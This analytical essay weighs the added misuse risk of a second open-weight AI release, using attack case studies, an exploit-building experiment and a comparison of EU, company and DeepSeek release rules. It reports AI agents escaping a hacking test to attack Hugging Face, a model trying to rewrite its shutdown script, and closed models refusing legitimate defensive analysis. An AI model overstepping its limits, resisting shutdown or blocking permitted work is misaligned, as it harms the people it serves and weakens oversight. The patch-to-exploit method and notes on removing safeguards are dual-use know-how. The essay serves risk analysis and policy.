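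Ready-made variants mostly depict people with a public following. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate is unlikely to find a variant of that classmate and would have to make one. How much a second release adds to this kind of abuse therefore depends more on how little data and hardware people need to train a variant than on how many variants others have shared. For abuse of celebrities, the number of shared variants matters more. A new base model with no variants adds little to that abuse until its users have built up a collection, after which it may produce convincing images that the old model couldn't.

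The hosting site also makes a difference. On Civitai, 35% of the Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined depicted real people, compared with 14.5% on Hugging Face, which had stricter rules on consent. Civitai did enforce its ban on photorealistic models of children. It had blocked 400 attempts to upload models built for child abuse material, and the researchers found no variant that broke the ban. Sites can keep derivatives off their pages when they try, but not out of private exchanges. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material.

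Compared with image generators, language models have fewer uses that require a separate derivative for each victim. A fraudster can describe the bank or relative they want to imitate in a prompt, so an unmodified model does almost as well as a fine-tuned one. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but their existence doesn't show that they work better than the originals. Adding real hacking skill to a large model costs far more than a volunteer can usually spend. Ready-made derivatives of a popular second language model are therefore likely to add less to fraud or hacking than those of a popular second image generator would add to image misuse.

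### One more version without safeguards

People publish versions of major open-weight models with the safeguards removed soon after release. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such text models already exist. One more therefore usually gives a misuser nothing new. The versions vary in quality, though, because removing safeguards can damage a model's other abilities. If 20 versions of equally capable models already exist and their quality varies at random, the next one has a 1 in 21 chance of being better than all of them, and even then the improvement will probably be slight.

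A second release adds to the risk of misuse if it is better at the harmful task or runs on cheaper hardware. A version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards would give a hacker something that a similar version of Kimi K3 couldn't, even though the original models have the same headline score. The number of versions without safeguards is therefore a poor measure of the added risk.

Companies have also begun to host these versions, so customers need no graphics card or technical skill. Lambert's October podcast linked to two companies that sell access to models without safeguards, including a DeepSeek model. Once such a service exists, its operator can add a second release in a day or so.

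## Which models turn up in recorded attacks

Investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used, so recorded attacks provide little evidence on whether attackers care most about having the newest or best-supported model. In one of the few cases where investigators could identify the model, the attacker had used an old one for an easy task.

### LameHug and PromptLock

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported on LameHug, malware that hackers had emailed to government officials. The program contained written descriptions of what its operators wanted from a victim's computer, sent them to a language model, and ran the commands the model returned. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1220* describes it as the first known malware to use a language model in this way. Investigators linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments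 attribute to Russian military intelligence.

LameHug used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba trained for programming. According to CERT-UA, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the malware sent its requests to Hugging Face's hosted service rather than to a copy the hackers ran themselves. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking methods, adds that the model wrote one-line Windows commands for collecting documents and details of the machine.

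The hackers' reasons aren't public, but they probably didn't care much about privacy from the host, because Hugging Face could see the requests and close the account. They could have run the model themselves, since at 4 bits it would have fitted on a gaming card. They also didn't need the best model available. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was eight months old, Alibaba had since released Qwen3, and plenty of models could write such short commands, so a second release with similar scores would have added nothing to this attack.

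A month later the security firm ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. ESET had found samples of the program, which it named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a public site that scans uploaded files for malware. According to Infosecurity Magazine, ESET stressed that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack. The following week academics contacted ESET, and the program turned out to be a New York University research prototype, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025).

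*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype, which used both sizes of gpt-oss, published by OpenAI that same month. News reports said the model ran "locally", meaning on the researchers' own server rather than the victim's machine. A criminal could do the same. ESET explained in The Hacker News (2025) that such a program can contact a server where the attacker runs the model instead of downloading several gigabytes of weights.

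The researchers said they used only open-weight models because commercial services block requests connected with ransomware and suspend the accounts that make them, and because anyone with ordinary hardware could then repeat the attack without depending on another company. Both reasons apply to any open-weight model capable of the attack, however old. Software support may also have influenced the choice of gpt-oss, since the team's inference engine, Ollama, could run it without extra work. They tested no other models, so their results don't show whether one from before August 2025 would have done as well.

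They also left the models' safeguards in place. The larger model identified slightly more of the sensitive files, 69% against 63% for the smaller one, but often refused to read their contents. It completed that step in 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the type of computer, while the smaller model did so in 90% to 100%. The weaker model was therefore better at this step for someone who doesn't remove the safeguards, which no general benchmark would have predicted.

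Academics built PromptLock, so it is weak evidence of which models criminals prefer. It is better evidence about attribution, because ESET had the whole program and could name the model but couldn't tell who had written the program or why.

### What threat reports can count

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they catch. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-backed group that used Claude, a closed model, to attack about 30 organisations. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers LameHug, as well as experimental malware that prompted Google's closed model Gemini to rewrite the malware's code. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI reports banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a surveillance tool, which appeared to run on Meta's open-weight Llama. OpenAI came across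 the tool only because its makers also used ChatGPT.

These reports describe cases and don't estimate the share of attackers who use open-weight models. People who have tried to judge from such evidence disagree. Blanco reports Nathan Lambert's view that public information suggests most documented attacks used closed models, not open ones. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects that attackers won't rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block attackers who use them.

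Both could be right, because closed models are much easier to catch in use. Let $x$ be the share of AI-assisted attacks that use an open-weight model. Let $q_o$ be the chance that investigators identify the model when it is open, and $q_c$ the chance when it is closed. The share of open-weight models among documented cases is then

$$\frac{x\,q_o}{x\,q_o+(1-x)\,q_c}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attacks use open-weight models, and that investigators identify the model in 40% of attacks using closed models but only 2% of attacks using open ones. Open-weight models would then account for about 5% of the documented cases in which the model is known.

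The provider of a closed model can give investigators its records, but investigators can see the records of a privately run open-weight model only if they seize the machine. They could identify the model LameHug used because the malware called it while running on victims' computers, and so had to contain its name. If the hackers had used the model beforehand to write ordinary malware, investigators would have found only the malware. Recorded cases involving open-weight models therefore come disproportionately from malware that calls a model as it runs, which may be a small part of how attackers use these models.

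Saxe cites CrowdStrike, which documented attackers using AI to build malware and the systems that control it, and Google, which documented scripts that a model wrote during an operation. He argues that open-weight models can now support such work in private. If he is right, more of it will go unrecorded as attackers switch to them.

Closed models are better, which gives attackers a reason to put up with monitoring. In mid-October 2026, the top eight models on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard were all closed, according to Newsroom America (2026). That reason is weakening as the lead shrinks. On AISI's hacking tests, the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

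The companies that publish this evidence also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and warns about an open-weight competitor. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and argues for them, and Nvidia, whose chief executive wants more American open models, sells the chips they run on. These interests cast more doubt on some reports than on others. Anthropic gains little commercially from disclosing that spies used Claude, though it can present the disclosure as proof that its monitoring works. Its warnings about GLM-5.3 align with its interests, but CAISI and other testers also found the model unusually good at hacking.

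### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing records by carrying out an attack themselves. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) did this with GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*.

They used a known weakness in how companies release software. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix to its Firefox browser before it sends users the update. In the meantime, anyone can study the code, work out which flaw it repairs and attack users who don't have the update yet. Security researchers call this interval the *patch gap*. Turning a fix into an attack used to take considerable time and expertise, or access to one of the best closed models.

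Researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per Firefox version to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public when each came out. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version.

That figure excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment for the model to practise in. About $6,000 of that went on the six attacks. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a person couldn't have paid for the preparation. The $1,000 figure applies to someone who already has a working set-up, so the risk to Firefox users depends partly on whether anybody shares one.

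Six successes out of six are also weaker evidence than they sound. Even if the attempts were independent, a method that works only 61% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding six times in a row. The attempts weren't fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same additional, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

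The researchers paid companies for access to GLM-5.3, and none of those companies, including Z.ai, blocked the work. This attack depended on the model's skill at building attacks and on no host stopping the researchers. The model's small hardware needs or first-day support in llama.cpp wouldn't have mattered, since the companies ran the model.

The same method failed on Google's Chrome, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on computing there too. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had broken into Chrome in Anthropic's test, but it started from a known bug. Ament and colleagues don't regard their failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. Better instructions might have worked, and so might Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its early results suggested that it could be stronger at this kind of task, and its weights were due in early November. If it breaks into Chrome with the same set-up, that would be direct evidence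 that a later release improves performance.

That evidence is incomplete for GLM-5.3, because Epoch AI's summary gives no result for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 on the same task. GLM-5.2 would probably have struggled with Firefox, since it completed none of the 100 tasks in Anthropic's second test, but a few runs with the earlier models would have shown how much of the threat was new.

To narrow the patch gap, Epoch AI advises defenders to keep fixes private until they are ready to release, and to release them sooner. Firefox and Chrome both issue updates every week, but a week is still longer than the two days GLM-5.3 had. Epoch AI does not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

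### Lambert's argument and its revision

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026, and on 6 October Lambert argued that little harm had followed. People had discussed Mythos Preview as a new class of cyber weapon when Anthropic announced it in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos Preview's level and anyone could download it, but there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump.

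Blanco objects that an attack can happen without anyone attributing it to a particular model. How much the lack of reports proves depends on how likely such use was to become public. If someone initially put the probability that criminals were using GLM-5.3 for serious attacks at 50%, and such use had a 10% chance of becoming public within six weeks, six weeks without a report should lower their estimate only to 47%. If the chance was 80%, their estimate should fall to 17%. For crimes that investigators take months to trace, the 10% chance is more realistic.

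Lambert's argument is stronger against the most dramatic forecasts. If criminals had used the model to bring down power grids or banks, people would have noticed, even if no one could identify the model. Six weeks without such an event is modest evidence against an immediate disaster, though attackers might need longer to prepare one.

A run of serious software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, mostly standing by the argument but admitting he was nervous about it. He wrote that he should have explained what he meant by "fine" and given more credit to the people in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how companies work with software. Someone who already expected trouble from AI might call that fine,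 but the word was too mild for anyone else.

When some critics told Lambert that nobody in the field had ever predicted a true disaster, he cited examples from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had warned that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thought the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" was more reasonable, but noted that so far the chaos had mainly affected people who run large digital products.

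Lambert also discussed the Firefox experiment, pointing out that a working attack is only one step because the hacker still has to get people to visit the page. This isn't much of an obstacle, since phishing emails have brought people to malicious pages for decades and even small models can write them.

After his revision, the two sides are closer than they sound. Both expect more attacks and a lot of repair work. They disagree about how bad the transition will be and whether withholding weights would have made it easier. Counting incidents can't settle either question, because that would require knowing how many would have happened without GLM-5.3.

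### The models behind Black October

The best-known flaw of that month was PHP2Shell, a pair of bugs in PHP, the software behind about 70% of the world's websites. The bugs let an attacker take over the machine that runs a site. According to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find them, and Wiz, part of Google Cloud, used Gemini 4 Argon. Both models are closed, and both firms were looking for flaws so they could be fixed.

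A 2024 audit had already found one of the two bugs, but PHP's developers had more pressing problems, couldn't agree on a fix and didn't see how anyone could exploit it. Two years later, AI made it practical to exploit the bug.

Calif found the bugs in early August, and a small group then spent about ten weeks secretly preparing a fix. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), the bugs' reference numbers appeared on forums on 20 October, and Calif accidentally published a video of its working attack the same day. The next morning another company, Chainguard, released software that contained the fix, hours before the official patch.

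*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the bugs to 17 October, so the leaks of 20 and 21 October can't explain them. Either the attackers found the bugs themselves, with or without AI, or they learned of them earlier by some other route.

Attackers also used AI once they had the exploit. A suspected China-linked group used AI assistance to take full control of 25 servers and break into a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). In another attack, hackers obtained password data from a European government body, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports signs that they used AI agents. Such signs can suggest that attackers used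 a model, but they don't establish whether it was GLM-5.3, Claude or another one.

The damage from PHP2Shell was also smaller than feared. Britain took 32 government services offline, but most of these shutdowns were precautions while staff installed the patch, according to *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported confirmed attacks but no mass wave. The month's other major flaw, in the programming platform GitLab, had been in the code since 2014. It affected organisations that run their own copies, and GitLab had already patched its main website.

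Black October is poor evidence that open-weight models had begun to cause serious harm, since the only models with a confirmed role in PHP2Shell are closed. But it suggests how open and closed models could add to each other's effects. Closed models help defenders find more flaws, which leads to more published fixes. Silcock observes that as soon as a security patch is announced, people now use AI models to quickly derive an exploit from it. Epoch AI's experiment showed that GLM-5.3 can do this with Firefox. If it can do the same with other software, people with an open model could have a brief opportunity to exploit every flaw that a closed model finds.

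### Hugging Face's defence with GLM-5.2

In the best-documented AI attack of 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a hacking test broke into Hugging Face in July. METR, which investigated in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Investigators could reconstruct it in such detail because OpenAI was running the models and could provide records of what they did, which nobody could have done for a downloaded model on a stranger's server.

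Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with hosted closed models, but they refused, so it used GLM-5.2. A software team describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged a request to scan the program OpenWorker for security problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also refused requests. Investigating an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out, so a cautious safeguard will block some defenders.

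Hugging Face therefore chose an open-weight model for nearly the same reason as the New York University team. Both wanted a model that was good enough and that no provider would stop them from using, and neither chose one for its benchmark scores.

The episode has become a standard argument for openness. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more, and that a critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* makes the more modest case that open models let defenders use the same class of tools as attackers. A single company's experience can support that claim better than it can support Delangue's.

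Developers of closed models can also reduce the problem by placing fewer restrictions on vetted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a company that discovers a break-in at night may not have time to apply for approval.

The benefit of a new model, like its risk, should be judged against earlier models. GLM-5.2 had been out only about a month when Hugging Face used it to analyse the break-in. DeepSeek V4-Pro was already available, had nearly the same general scores, and might have done the analysis just as well. If so, Hugging Face benefited from having some capable open-weight model, and GLM-5.2's release added little to its defence. If the analysis depended on GLM-5.2's greater skill at hacking, that skill would also have been new to attackers.

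## How release rules count these additions

AI release rules often let a developer do less work if the new model resembles an existing one. How well such a rule handles a second release depends on which differences the developer has to examine. Some cover little beyond scores on dangerous tasks, while others also cover who will be able to use the model.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

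The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety and security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. These developers must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the model.

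A developer can skip part of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer also has to know enough about it to make the comparison and have no other reason to think it unsafe. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

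1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
2. On every relevant benchmark it scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. There is no known difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and no other reason to expect an increase.

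*Propensities* are how a model tends to behave. *Affordances* are what it can do or reach once deployed, for instance through tools. The chapter lists both alongside other sources of risk, including how a developer distributes the model and how many people use it.

The second condition is hard to meet if read strictly. Two equally good models rarely get identical scores, so on five independent benchmarks the new one would score lower on all five only about 3% of the time. The margin of error and the allowance for small gains make the condition workable, but they also let the developer decide which gains count as small.

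The third condition could cover most of what a second release adds. A small version that many more people can run changes the number of users, and good support for tools changes the affordances. A looser licence is part of how a developer distributes a model, although its effect on risk is hard to foresee. A better base for fine-tuning is a difference in capabilities, but the condition covers only *known* differences, and a developer who hasn't tried to fine-tune both models for a harmful task doesn't know of any.

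Most derivatives appear after the developer has made the comparison. The EU relies on a separate rule for these. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. This rule works for a company, but not for an anonymous account that uploads a modified model.

A developer whose model fails the test has to do the full assessment, but failing doesn't itself block a release. If the model passes, the developer doesn't need independent external evaluators, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

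Small models may escape the chapter altogether. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 45 trillion tokens, as many as Inkling, would need about

$$6\times(3\times10^{10})\times(4.5\times10^{13})\approx 8\times10^{24}$$

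operations. At 4 bits that model would fit on the best gaming card, and unless the Commission designated it individually, its developer might not have to apply the test at all.

### Doing less because a rival did less

Several companies' safety policies also allow comparisons with existing models, but as a reason to relax safeguards. GovAI found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published policies in October 2025 referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly.

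OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had the most detailed provision. If another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards in that area. It first had to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's policy allowed a similar step on the ground that the company's own contribution to the risk would be small, and committed it to press the US government for regulation.

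Google DeepMind applied the idea to protecting weights from theft. It might accept weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available ones that had weaker security. An open-weight release can therefore weaken the case for guarding closed models of the same ability, which no benchmark measures. But the first such release has most of that effect, and a comparable second one adds little.

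Meta's February 2025 policy set the test that was hardest for a model to fail, because a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Once two comparable models are available, each developer can argue that the scenario could occur with the other's model, so neither reaches the critical level. GovAI found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

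A legal analogy in GovAI's brief shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Suppose a worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable. (Meta has since published an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, which Tse and colleagues cite for acknowledging that methods of monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped.)

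According to GovAI, a company that wants to use such a provision must judge that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise total risk. The first judgement is hard even for a company's own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The second is hard because companies keep some safeguards secret.

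The first two judgements are easier when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone can download it and test what it does without safeguards. The third still has to be made. For misuse, GovAI argues that total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. It considers the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold.

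These conditions are a useful checklist for a second open-weight release, because something the release adds can make each of them fail. People are more likely to have heard of a model with a large community. A model that runs on a home computer, or that llama.cpp supports from the first day, is easier to switch to. A model built on a different base may succeed where the other fails. The company provisions don't specifically require a developer to examine any of these additions, though OpenAI's condition about overall risk could be read to include them.

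GovAI notes that using rivals this way is unusual. European transport regulators also compare a new system with existing ones, but to make sure the new one is at least as safe. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy, which makes comparison with existing models the first step in every release. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, though users had saved copies. It is therefore unclear whether the policy is in force as published.

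DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It makes separate comparisons for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are nearly the same four dangers as in the EU's chapter. As 赵 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a model's overall ranking doesn't count. A general index that scores Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 equally would therefore not decide their tiers, and GLM-5.3 could be in a higher tier than Kimi K3 for hacking.

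| Tier | Result in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Standard evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", strict mitigation, considering a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

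The red lines are outcomes that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. It takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in which risk depends on where people deploy the model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. DeepSeek doesn't define the L3 safety margin as a number. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and does not commit to publishing the full analysis, so outsiders would have to take the margin on trust.

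DeepSeek approves hosted access and downloadable weights separately. Before publishing weights, it tests the model without the filters that run on its own servers, because those filters don't come with the download. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. Unlike OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, this test doesn't involve training the model for harm, so it can miss differences in how well models serve as bases for fine-tuning.

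The policy also deals briefly with licences. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that licence agreements and use policies are meant to cover each of the listed harms. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, so this measure will do little unless the company switches to another one.

When each developer compares its model only with the last one, there is no fixed limit. The red lines provide one for L2 and L3 models but not for L1 models. An L1 model can't raise the highest level of harmful ability that people can download, because a stronger model is by definition already out. It can still add to risk by running on cheaper hardware, being easier to adapt or complementing the stronger model, but none of these affects its tier.

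The L1 ceiling also rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger model, even if nobody tested it for safety. The EU's test is better designed here because most reference models must have passed an assessment themselves, although models from before July 2025 are exempt.

A developer could also lower a model's tier by weakening one of its abilities. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models before publishing weights. The lower tier is justified if the reduction survives fine-tuning. But if outsiders can easily restore the ability, the tier will be too low, because attackers will use the restored version.

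### New tests after a material change

Tse and colleagues base retesting on changes to a model rather than on its scores. Under their November 2026 framework, developers should retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, post-training, architecture, tool use and agent abilities, or mode of release. A developer would therefore need new tests if it published the weights of a model it had previously only hosted, or moved from vetted users to unrestricted downloads, even if the weights were unchanged.

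Tse and colleagues' framework accounts for a better base model more directly than the other rules do. Under it, developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, not by what it does on release. A model counts as broadly acceptable only if it remains so after others modify it, for example by removing its safeguards. Where the risk is tolerable only with precautions, they recommend alternatives such as a staged release or access for approved users.

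It is less clear how far the framework covers cheaper access. A new small version has a different architecture and usually different training data, so it would need new tests. But the framework is limited to models near the frontier in areas relevant to risk, and it recommends only light evaluation for models well below the frontier. That approach suits a danger that comes mainly from well-resourced actors, but a small version also gives access to actors with fewer resources.

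The framework contains the ideas needed to take this into account. It treats ordinary users and single-machine developers as separate sources of threat, and counts the infrastructure a model depends on as part of its deployment environment. But it contains no instruction to compare a small model with the best earlier one for the same hardware. Thinking Machines considered accessibility when it assessed Inkling, but it did so voluntarily and reported no measurement.

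### The same small version under two rules

In the invented example of the gaming card owners, the second release matched the earlier model's score of 60, and its small version raised the best score available on a gaming card from 30 to 45. Suppose these are now scores for hacking, the best closed models score 80, and the earlier model qualifies as a safe reference under the EU's chapter.

| Version | EU test | DeepSeek's tiers |
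|---|---|---|
| Large, scoring 60 | Passes, so the developer can skip external evaluation | L2, so it needs red-line analysis and committee approval |
| Small, scoring 45 | Should fail, because far more people can run it | L1, so it needs only standard evaluation |

The two rules give opposite answers. DeepSeek's is stricter on the large version, which adds nothing in the example, and more lenient on the small one, which adds 150 expected successes. It is lenient on the small version because it compares it with the strongest downloadable model on any hardware, and the small version's 45 is well below that model's 60. DeepSeek's staff might still notice the problem, since 程 reports that they have to record a model's marginal and cumulative contribution to risk. But nothing in the L1 tier requires them to act on it.

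The result under the EU rules depends heavily on how the developer reads the third condition. A developer who compares the small version with the large earlier model will find lower scores everywhere and may conclude that there is nothing more to examine. It will then reach the right answer only if it recognises that more users could increase the risk. If it compares the small version with the best earlier gaming-card model, the small version fails immediately, because its score of 45 is higher than the earlier model's 30. But the developer chooses the reference model and has good reason to choose the large one.

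Comparing each version with the strongest earlier model that runs on similar hardware would improve both rules. DeepSeek would then put the small version in L2, and the EU's test would no longer depend on whether a developer thought about access.

Even then, both rules would barely cover some of the harms for which cheap access matters most. Fraud against individuals and sexual images of private people aren't among the four dangers in either rule, though large-scale deception might fall under manipulation. A small model that was much better at imitating a bank's staff could pass both rules because its hacking and biology scores were low.

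### Does counting access block everything?

One objection is that almost every release makes something easier. A new model may be faster than the last one, have a clearer guide, work in more engines or come with a simpler licence. If any such difference required a full assessment, nearly every open-weight release would need one, including those from university groups that can't pay for it. People would lose useful models, and evaluators would spend time assessing better installation guides instead of testing models with new hacking skills. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to the frontier partly to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem.

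A release rule needs to count only how capable the model is at harmful tasks, including after fine-tuning, and who can use that capability. A better guide or a looser licence matters only if it changes one of these. A developer could choose three levels of hardware, such as a gaming card, a 128 GB desktop and a rented server, and find the best earlier model for each. It could then run the same harmful-task tests on the old and new models. If the new model is no better at any level, the developer can leave its conveniences out of the assessment unless there is a specific reason to think they bring in new users.

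This reply is sound but doesn't fully answer the objection. Small models improve so quickly that a good new one will usually beat its predecessors on the same hardware, so a rule that counts every increase in access would still apply to a large share of releases. The rule also needs a minimum level, below which a model is too weak to help with the task. An improvement that stays below this level shouldn't delay a release. Testers can estimate this level more easily for hacking than for biology.

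Some access comes from work others do later, such as writing a harness or publishing derivatives. A developer can't measure this at launch, and a rule that required developers to predict every derivative would block nearly every release. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring publicly hosted derivatives after release and periodically reviewing whether the threshold for new releases should change. They also see the sites that distribute models as the natural place to control access once the developer no longer can. These sites can count a derivative's downloads, which the developer could only have guessed.
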